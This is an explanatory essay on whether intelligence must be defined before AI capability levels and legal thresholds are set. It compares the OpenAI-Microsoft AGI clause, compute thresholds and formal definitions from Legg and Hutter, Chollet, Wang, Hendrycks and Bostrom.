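# Whether intelligence must be defined before AI levels and thresholds are set

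## The question and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and courts have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that depend on how capable a system is. Such rules may require tests before a company releases a system, or ban some kinds of system. Rule-makers disagree about how to specify which systems a rule covers. Some think they must first agree on what intelligence is. Others think they can list the abilities that worry them, or measure the computation used to train a system, without defining intelligence.

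The scope of a contract between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest partner, depended on the meaning of one such word. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology from September 2020, but the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, AI at human level over a wide range of cognitive tasks. In early 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company. His complaint, as The Decoder quoted it, described the model GPT-4 as AGI and therefore outside the licence, and according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* he wanted the court to rule so. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit frivolous. The two sides could have agreed on all of GPT-4's test scores and still disagreed about whether the licence covered it. A published scale would not have settled the matter either.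 Researchers at Google DeepMind had placed the leading chatbots of the time at the lowest level of their AGI scale, "Emerging", and a jury would still have had to decide whether that level counted as AGI under the licence.

In April 2026 the two companies dropped the condition. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 however far the technology advances, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. A date is easy to check, which suits two companies dividing up revenue. But it is unrelated to what a system can do, so it is of little use to a legislator who wants to stop AI from helping someone build a weapon. That legislator needs some scale and a point on it. Must rule-makers define "intelligence" before they set levels and thresholds for AI?

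### From a definition to a rule

Between an idea of intelligence and a legal duty lie five steps:

1. A definition names a property, such as intelligence, or skill at finding flaws in software.
2. A test measures how much of the property a system has.
3. A cut divides the scale of results into levels.
4. A rule attaches a duty, a permission or a ban to a level.
5. Someone certifies which systems have reached the level, and revises the definition, the test or the cut when it no longer serves.

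Someone may accept that each step depends on the one before it and still deny that the whole sequence depends on a definition of intelligence. An agency cannot attach a duty to a level that nobody has set, but it may well be able to set a level on a scale without a good account of what the scale measures.

American officials set export controls on computers in the 1990s with very little definition at the start. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review of the field's vocabulary, recounts the case. Officials wanted to keep powerful machines from the country's adversaries, so they measured power in theoretical operations per second and controlled exports of "high-performance computers" above an initial threshold of 195 million. But chips improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Adversaries obtained the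 computing power they needed anyway, and the controls may have harmed the American computer industry. The case gives some support to both sides of the argument, because officials could apply the rule without a theory of what makes a computer powerful, but within a few years the rule no longer fit its purpose well.

### Kinds of definition

People disagree partly because they mean different activities by "defining". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts a commission that defines a border and aims at precision, a supreme court that defines "person" and aims at fairness, and a chemist who defines gold and aims at accuracy. A definition that is good by one of these standards may be poor by another.

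Four kinds of definition matter for AI rules, and the word "unemployed" can illustrate them all. *Definition*, by the philosopher David Hitchcock, lists drafting a labour force survey as one occasion for defining a term, since the drafters must decide which people without a job to label "unemployed".

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. Defining "unemployed" as "without a paid job" gives a learner enough to understand the word but leaves open whether a retired teacher is unemployed. A working definition is one that somebody adopts for a stated purpose, without claiming that it is the only correct one. An economist studying how long people search for jobs might say that, in her article, "unemployed" means wanting a job and not having one. An operational definition specifies the test or procedure that decides whether the term applies. A survey might count people as unemployed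 if they did no paid work last week and looked for some in the past four weeks, so an interviewer could easily classify the retired teacher. A legal definition sets who or what a rule covers. A statute on benefits might cover only people registered at a job centre, because its drafters had to decide who gets money. The same person can be unemployed under the survey's definition and not under the statute's, without either definition being mistaken.

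These kinds of definition overlap. A legal definition is also operational if it specifies the test for whether something meets it, but not all legal definitions do. Some laws and contracts use a term without defining it, and courts in many jurisdictions then give the term its ordinary meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* concludes that a court may therefore interpret "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" in a way that no specialist intended.

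A definition can also fall between reporting what a word means and inventing a meaning for it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is fit for a given job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the foot. People had a rough idea of that length, and someone could improve on it by declaring that a foot is the present length of a certain rod. An explication has to preserve the uses that matter but may depart from the old concept elsewhere. It matters a great deal whether an explication would satisfy those who want a definition before any rule, because finding a concept of intelligence that is good enough for a licensing scheme is a far smaller task than establishing what intelligence really is.

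A definition can also be a way of taking a position on an issue. Hitchcock calls this advocating, and distinguishes it from reporting a meaning and stipulating one. Someone who insists that no existing system is "real" AGI may be reporting how researchers use the term or arguing that a rule should not apply yet, and readers cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

### What a definition of advanced AI is for

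*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems. It starts from the purposes a definition may serve rather than trying to pick the correct one, and it distinguishes three such purposes. Engineers define AI to build it, and their definitions mark the borders of their field and its long-range goals. Social scientists and others define it to study its effects on the world. Legislators define it to regulate it, so they want a definition that a law can use.

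The institute sorted the terms by what they describe and judged how well each group would serve a regulator. Terms for the form of a system, such as AGI, superintelligence or "strong AI" (a machine that really has a mind), are the best known, and they let the public debate the goals that the leading laboratories profess. But people use them inconsistently and have no agreed way to measure progress towards them. Terms for a route to advanced AI, such as whole-brain emulation (simulating a brain in fine detail), tie a law to one technology and may fail when research moves elsewhere. A regulator may be able to apply terms for an effect on society, such as "transformative AI", only after the effect has happened.

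The institute thought the most promising terms for regulation were those that name critical capabilities, meaning particular dangerous abilities such as a system's ability to replicate itself in the real world. On this view, it matters little for regulation whether a single system has become fully general, since a narrower one may already be dangerous. The drawbacks are that nobody can be sure of listing every dangerous ability in advance, and that experts disagree about how to test for those listed. The institute reached this judgement by comparing concepts, and cited a few historical misfires, such as the export controls, in support. It did not draw on a record of AI laws that had worked or failed.

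The institute also did not think that ambiguity made a term unusable. It observed that people conduct environmental policy without a settled definition of "the environment". The comparison works for the name of a field, but much less well for a threshold. A permit to discharge waste into a river has to name a substance and an amount, and it would be useless if it referred only to harm to "the environment".

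The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the institute adopts as a starting point, requires that a legal definition be neither too broad nor too narrow, and that it be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the definition will cover it. None of these criteria requires a definition to capture what intelligence is. This supports those who would regulate without settling that question, but not decisively, because nobody can judge a definition too broad or too narrow without some prior idea of what the law should cover. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that must be an idea of intelligence or only of the harm to prevent.

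### Capabilities, levels, thresholds and proxies

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, such as finding software flaws without help. A claim about a capability has to include the conditions, because a system that finds flaws with an expert's help may find none alone.

A level is one band on an ordered scale of AI systems, and a threshold is a point on a scale at which a duty, permission or ban begins to apply. In school, for example, a grade of B is a level, which by itself only describes a pupil's work. The pass mark is a threshold, because a pupil who falls below it must repeat the year. Somebody can therefore publish levels of AI without regulating anything, but the descriptions may need more care once a company's right to sell its product depends on them.

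Rule-makers can set thresholds on different scales. A capability threshold is based on what a system can do, usually something dangerous. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the system (floating-point operations, or FLOP). One proposed definition of "frontier model" covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while another covers models with specified dangerous capabilities. A third approach compares each model with the most capable ones in existence. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that this approach requires continual updates from regulators and could stop covering a harmful model merely because its competitors had overtaken it.

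Compute thresholds rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is hard to measure. A developer can count operations, but officials want to know what the finished model can do, which the count may not reflect. Words can also serve as proxies. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and they banned placing such weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send a nuclear weapon through space without, strictly speaking, putting it in orbit. A more exact definition of "orbit" would not have solved the problem, because the phrase was clear enough but covered less than the drafters cared about. The institute calls this governance misspecification.

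### AGI and superintelligence

The institute's list has about twenty definitions of AGI alone, and they differ in substance. Some require human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and others on almost all tasks, or all. Some require that a system can already do the tasks, and others only that it could learn them. One definition has a weak version, which requires satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, and a strong version, which requires the ability to perform every task that a human can. GPT-4 could plausibly have met the weak version but did not meet the strong one. If Musk's contract claim had reached a verdict on its merits, the choice between the two versions might have decided it.

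The meaning of "AGI" has also shifted. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article the journalist George Musser wrote after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, describes how many people have come to conflate generality with superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats the two as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were barely articulate but, in his view, general. He concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, denies that today's systems qualify, because they need so much text to learn what they know and so much computing power to answer even a simple question. Both men know how the systems work but disagree about which property "general" should refer to, so further benchmark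 scores would not settle their disagreement.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive fields. The definitions on the institute's list vary in how much better the AI must be, from "significantly more intelligent than humans" to a gap like that between humans and insects, and it is hard to imagine a test for the latter. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Six days later, a presidential order directed federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", a change that Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes. Below, "superintelligence" keeps its older meaning.

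### Three positions

Some argue that intelligence must be defined first, because a rule cannot operate until its makers have settled what its central term means. Others argue that rule-makers can name, test and restrict particular dangerous abilities without defining intelligence. A third view is that people refine the definition and the test together over time. They start with a rough concept, build a test for it, and revise whichever of the two gives results they cannot accept.

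The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. A contributor to The Conversation argued that laws "simply will not operate" without a usable definition of AI, but did not want legislators to wait for philosophers to agree on one. Philosophers had met in 2014 to discuss consciousness and the mind and had reached no consensus. The writer thought legislators could start with a definition borrowed from AI researchers, but conceded that regulators would have to divide intelligence into many separate abilities to test and certify anything, and that this might conflict with any definition of intelligence as something general.

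## What the main definitions of intelligence count

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 came from reference works and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many express the same idea in different words, but some conflict. One psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge a person already has, while another defined it as the capacity to acquire capacity. A well-read adult would probably rank above a quick six-year-old under the first definition but might rank below the child under the second.

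Legg and Hutter thought most of the entries had three ideas in common: that intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, has to do with success at some goal, and depends on adapting to new goals and surroundings. They condensed these ideas into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also granted that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

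### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that phrase into a formula. In their setup, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts repeatedly, and its environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test can be described this way.

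An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
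- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

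An example with only two environments shows how the sum works. One is a game in which the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last, and the other is chess. Suppose that describing the button game takes 3 bits and describing chess takes 10 (real descriptions would be far longer). The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can expect a reward of 0.9 at chess and 0 at the button game, so it scores 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009. A small learning program that remembers its last two moves can expect 0.9 at the button game and 0 at chess, so it scores 0.9/8, or about 0.11, which makes it 128 times as intelligent as Deep Blue by this measure.

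Legg and Hutter argued that the full measure would also rank a simple general learner above Deep Blue, and they thought this was right because Deep Blue could not exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. That ranking makes sense for measuring generality, but the measure would be a poor guide for an official worried about a program that only designs toxins, which would score close to zero.

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how an agent gets its results. An impossibly large table of stored answers would score as well as an agent that reasons, and they accepted this because they cared about what a system could do. They also gave no credit for efficiency. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain.

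Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition differs from a test, and that a test can approximate what a definition states exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that deriving a practical one from the measure was not straightforward. It would also be hard to mark "human level" on the scale. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and thought it possible that some learning algorithms would do comparatively well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses.

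The choice of weights is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter could again cite intelligence tests, which reward the simple answer, but that shows only what the test writers count as intelligent.

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess very briefly. Suppose that on such a machine chess takes 3 bits and the button game takes 10. Deep Blue now scores 0.11 and the small learner 0.0009, although neither has changed. Adding or removing one bit halves or doubles a task's weight, so seven bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Mathematicians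 often regard the choice of machine as harmless because switching machines changes any program's minimum length by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how large the effect could be. They used a slightly more general version of the measure and focused on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for. AIXI is not computable, so it can't be run, but if any agent should score highly under every version of the measure, it should be AIXI.

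Leike and Hutter proved that, for some choices of machine, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score close to the maximum of 1. The proof uses an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with full reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with none. The measure can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and spread the remaining 0.1% over all the others. Every environment still has some weight, so the measure is still formally universal. But any agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999, and any agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001. The designer of the measure only has to find out which action AIXI takes first and make that action lead to hell. By a related argument, Leike and Hutter showed that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores almost as well as the best possible agent on some machine.

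Leike and Hutter acknowledged that these machines were unnatural, but nobody has managed to specify which machines are natural. One attempt rated machines by how easily they simulate one another, and it failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the problem among AIXI's limitations.

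The result is about worst cases, and it gives no reason to think that two simple, sensible machines would disagree much about advanced systems. A committee could also choose one machine by decree, just as it could define a foot as the length of a certain rod. That would be good enough for many legal purposes. But the committee would have no mathematical basis for its choice, and a company with a low score could reasonably ask why it didn't use a different machine.

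### Learning a lot from a little

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on what it achieves, even when its designers built in the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects that a developer who knows the task in advance can reach any level of skill by writing his own knowledge into the system or by giving it unlimited training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalize to the tasks.

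Priors are the relevant information that a system has before training begins. Chollet measures them as the share of a task's shortest good solution that the untrained system already contains. Irrelevant information barely counts against a system, so storing French verbs does not meaningfully lower a program's score for learning chess.

Experience is the relevant and new information that a system receives during training. Repeating a lesson counts against a system only if the system still needs it, so a quick learner that has absorbed everything useful after ten examples is not penalized for further repetitions.

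Generalization difficulty measures how much the final test differs from the training. It is zero if the shortest program that handles the training perfectly would also pass the test, but that program may fail. Suppose a system is trained on two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short program fits both by calling every positive number true, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and is also true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

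For each task, the definition combines these roughly as follows:

> contribution = value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also accounts for how likely each course of training is. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it uses the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so any practical version has to approximate them.

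Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and end up playing it equally well. For both, the task's value is 1, skill is 0.9, generalization difficulty is 0.6, and priors are 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 to reach that skill, and the second needs 0.8. The first scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.8, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.6. On Chollet's definition, the first is three times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

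Whether this difference should matter to regulators depends on what they are worried about. Chollet distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces, and attributes skill only to the program. In his terms, the method that trains a neural network is the intelligent system, and the finished network, if it learns nothing further, is a product of intelligence. A criminal who obtains a finished network that finds flaws in banking software has no reason to care how much training it needed. But a fast learner might pick up a dangerous skill after its release and official tests. Chollet's quantity seems more useful for foreseeing that problem than for judging the danger of a fixed product.

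Chollet also leaves out computing power, time, energy and the risks a system runs while it learns. A system that studies ten examples for a month can score as high as one that studies them for a second. He left these out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on, and he suggested that others could add the rest.

Chollet disagrees most sharply with Legg and Hutter over the range of tasks. He argues that no system can be intelligent in an absolute sense, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Human abilities are specialized too. People can find a near-perfect shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very crude rule when looking for the longest route. Chollet therefore argues that a measure of intelligence must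 be tied to a stated range of tasks, and that the range that makes sense today is the one humans care about.

Legg and Hutter had already answered a critic who used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They replied that the theorem assumes every problem counts equally, while their measure gives more weight to simple environments. This is a fair answer, but it makes the measure depend on the weights, which in turn depend on the reference machine. Chollet's measure also needs weights, which he calls the values of the tasks and admits are subjective.

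In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet could agree, since his similarly titled paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, does not claim to have found the "one true" definition. He wanted a definition that would guide research and support a benchmark. The benchmark, ARC, is a set of visual puzzles meant to rely only on knowledge that humans are probably born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes.

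### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Chollet counts how much information a learner uses, but not how much computation. The computer scientist Pei Wang makes scarcity of both central in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

According to SciPod's summary of the paper, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a proper procedure for solving its problem, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to carry the procedure out. A pocket calculator has both when it multiplies two numbers, so on Wang's view multiplication does not require intelligence. A doctor in an emergency ward usually has neither, because she does not know exactly what is wrong with the patient and could not run every test even if she knew which ones might help. She has to act on the information she has and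 revise her opinion when test results come back.

Legg and Hutter give AIXI the highest possible score, but Wang's definition would seem to exclude it, because AIXI presupposes unlimited computing power and so never has to work with insufficient resources. Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and thought that any mention of limited resources was either superfluous or wrong. They reasoned that there is no need to mention limits if every real system has them, and that if someone discovered a way of computing without limits, it would be odd to deny that the extremely capable machines that resulted were intelligent.

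This objection is strong if a definition has to cover every conceivable system, but Wang wants a working definition. He takes his criteria from Carnap's work on explication: the definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Nobody will ever build a machine with unlimited resources, so a definition that handles such machines badly may still be a good guide for people who build real ones.

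Two commentaries on Wang's paper raise points that matter more for rules. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger part in the definition, since it plays a part when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A system might adapt constantly under severe limits and still do nothing very well. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) complains that Wang has defined intelligence rather than AI, and that the definition is really a theory of what intelligence is. If that is right, a legislator who adopted Wang's definition would be taking sides in a scientific dispute.

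The definition also has no scale, so it may help someone decide whether a system belongs to the category, but not how much adaptation counts as a little or a lot. Wang also distinguishes several research traditions that use the word "AI", including one that copies the structure of the brain, one that aims to solve practical problems and one that looks for general principles of thought. He warns that a regulation that suits one kind of AI may not suit another.

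### Scoring well on tests

Psychologists instead began with the tests. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet assembled 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, to assess children with learning problems. The results turned out to predict how well children did at school. Binet had a general idea of what he was looking for, which he called judgement or good sense, but the test was useful even to people who did not share that idea.

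People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem very different, such as explaining words and continuing patterns of shapes. The British psychologist Charles Spearman called what the scores have in common *g*, for general intelligence. This general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Some psychologists define intelligence as *g*.

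*g* describes a pattern in the differences between people, so if everyone had identical scores there would be no *g* to find, however clever they were. The intelligence quotient (IQ) is also relative, since it gives a person's position within a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter thought this unsuitable for machines, because one machine may perform many times better than another and the population changes whenever somebody builds a better model. Human results cannot establish whether scores also rise together across AI systems, which requires statistical analysis of those systems' own scores.

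In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. The obvious fault of this definition is that it rules out any objection that an intelligence test measures the wrong thing. It therefore removes the question of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Legg and Hutter were nevertheless quite sympathetic to it. They reasoned that if intelligence is an abstract ability that affects performance in many different tasks, then the ability to do the abstract problems in such tests may be the most concrete description of it available.

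Boring's remark is a purely operational definition, and rule-makers may well find it attractive because a licensing office could list the tests and the pass mark, and every developer would know what was required. But Legg and Hutter gave a good reason for caution by comparing intelligence tests with tests of randomness. Statisticians check a sequence for randomness by running a battery of tests on it. If they *defined* randomness as passing that battery, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every test. In the same way, a programmer could combine separate routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and word analogies into a program that had a respectable IQ but was nearly useless for anything else. IQ tests work for people partly because no human mind is built that way. An office that used Boring's approach would therefore have to keep changing its tests, and it would need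 some idea of what they were meant to measure to know which changes to make.

Later psychologists argued about how many abilities there are. Louis Thurstone proposed seven, and Joy Paul Guilford at one time proposed 120. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the flexible capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skill. Much of the field eventually adopted a hierarchy that includes both general intelligence and separate abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. In this model, a person can have high general intelligence and still have an unusually poor memory.

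*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on this model. The paper calls it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and reports that by the 2000s almost all the major individually administered clinical tests followed it openly or implicitly. One co-author, Kevin McGrew, wrote several of the cited works on the theory, so this is partly an insider's judgment, though the paper also refers readers to discussions of the model's limitations. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides those abilities into ten broad components.

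The model's main weakness as a basis for defining machine intelligence is that it was derived from human test scores. A memory test is informative about people partly because other abilities tend to go with memory, but a machine's abilities may be grouped quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. They also test the components separately, which makes it harder for a strong score to conceal a weak one. The total still depends on how much each component counts. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten equally to reward breadth, but the psychological model does not require this, and someone who thought that storing new memories mattered more than speed would rank some systems differently.

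### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apart from the term AGI itself, the definition does not mention intelligence or psychology. It counts results at work and requires a system to work largely on its own.

A definition based on work is attractive because work matters to almost everyone and the market already puts a price on it. Nobody has to choose a reference machine or decide whether memory is worth a tenth of the score. But someone still has to choose how to weight the work, because "most" could refer to jobs or to pay. Imagine a town with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000 each. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons outperforms people in 60% of the jobs, but those jobs bring in only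 $1.8 million of the town's $9.8 million in wages, or about 18%. The system would be AGI if "most" refers to jobs, but would fall far short if it refers to pay.

The definition also leaves out abilities that people are rarely paid to use. Parents look after their children without pay, so the ability to do that as well as a parent would not bring a system any closer to AGI. The ability to build a biological weapon wouldn't either, since very few people can earn a legitimate living that way. What counts as valuable work also changes. If machines take over a task completely, its price may collapse, and the people who used to do it will move to other work, in which they may still be better than the machines.

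Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as one of human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, because it measures cognitive abilities that most educated people have and does not directly predict automation. A system could match an educated adult in all ten components without having the specialised know-how of a tax lawyer, and a collection of narrow systems might do a great deal of valuable work with little ability to learn anything new. OpenAI's definition seems clearly the more useful of the two for a ministry of labour, which wants to know what will happen to jobs. It is less useful to a safety agency, which would like to know about a dangerous ability long before anyone makes money from it.

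### Far exceeding people

The definitions of AGI take human performance as the level to reach. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher standard. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that does much better than people in nearly every kind of thinking they care about. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing.

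Bostrom left open how such an intellect might work and whether it would be conscious. He wrote that it might think as a human does but many times faster, consist of many lesser minds that work together very well, or simply think better than any human. An examiner who gives a system one hard problem at a time, with no time limit, may miss a superhuman advantage in speed.

The definition has no unit, no list of kinds of thinking and no minimum size for the gap. It is also unclear whom the system should be compared with. In a 1998 essay, Bostrom had compared superintelligence with the best human brains in practically every field, a much higher standard than the ordinary person. A large company already does many things that none of its employees could do alone, so a system might easily surpass any individual and still fall short of a well-run organisation.

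Bostrom wanted a word for discussing what might happen if machines became vastly more capable than people, and that discussion does not require an exact threshold. The vagueness of his definition becomes a serious problem only when someone wants to ban superintelligence and has to tell a company whether its next model qualifies. The definition's breadth may then be a problem too. A system that was far better than any human at biology and hacking, but mediocre at everything else, would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, although it might be exactly the sort of system the ban's supporters had in mind.

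The last column of the table lists what someone would still have to decide before using each definition in a rule.

| Definition | What it counts | What it leaves out | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, from Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Computing cost, inner workings, consciousness | The reference machine, and a test that approximates the score |
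| Skill-acquisition efficiency, from Chollet | Skill gained on unfamiliar tasks, relative to priors and experience | Computing, time, energy, the danger of a skill once acquired | The range of tasks and the value of each |
| Adaptation under scarcity, from Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | How well the system finally does its tasks | A scale, and a test for it |
| Spearman's *g* | What people's scores on many mental tests have in common | Abilities outside the tests; any single system considered alone | The tests and the population |
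| Boring's remark | Whatever intelligence tests measure | Any standard for judging the tests | The tests |
| CHC-based definition of AGI, from Hendrycks and colleagues | The range of cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Physical skills, specialised professional know-how | The weight of each ability |
| OpenAI's charter | Better performance than humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unpaid work, dangerous abilities without a market | Whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay, and in which year |
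| Bostrom's superintelligence | Performance far beyond people in nearly all kinds of thinking | Narrow systems, however powerful | The list of fields, the size of the gap and the people to compare with |

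## Whether a definition has to come first

Each definition in the table leaves a choice to make before officials could use it in a rule. Some people think rule-makers should settle these choices before writing tests and thresholds. Others think rule-makers can start with tests, and that a good definition, if one ever emerges, will come from using them.

### Reasons to define first

People who use a word in different senses may argue without disagreeing about any fact. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the RAND Corporation (an American policy research organisation), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a system will first exist and the economist is predicting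 when it will change the economy.

The review also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Quoting only one of these dates would misrepresent what the researchers expected. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were phrased, since it is hard to see what work would be left for people once machines did every task better. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

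A second reason to define intelligence first is that nobody can check whether a test measures an undefined property. Boring's definition had the same fault, since it left no room to object that a test measured the wrong thing. Researchers already debate whether benchmarks for "language understanding" measure understanding at all (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*).

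The third reason is that a law has to give people notice of what it forbids. Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others, so nobody could know in advance whether they were breaking the law. A developer could make much the same complaint about a criminal ban on "superintelligence" that did not define the term. But the court added that the city was free to ban blocking the pavement or dropping litter. The city had to name the conduct it wanted to stop, which it could do without defining annoyance. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, so this argument is weaker for a reporting duty than for a criminal ban.

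### Knowing instances without a definition

The demand for a definition is much older than AI. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer and is quite sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, so that he can use the answer as a standard for judging particular acts. Euthyphro makes several attempts, and Socrates finds a fault in each.

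In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach objected to two assumptions behind this way of arguing. One is that people cannot know they are applying a word correctly unless they can define it. The other is that examples don't help people find out what a word means. A child knows that her dog is an animal and her bicycle isn't years before she can define "animal", and she learned the word from examples. Scholars still dispute whether Plato's Socrates held the view Geach attacked, but many people who call for a definition of intelligence seem to hold something like it.

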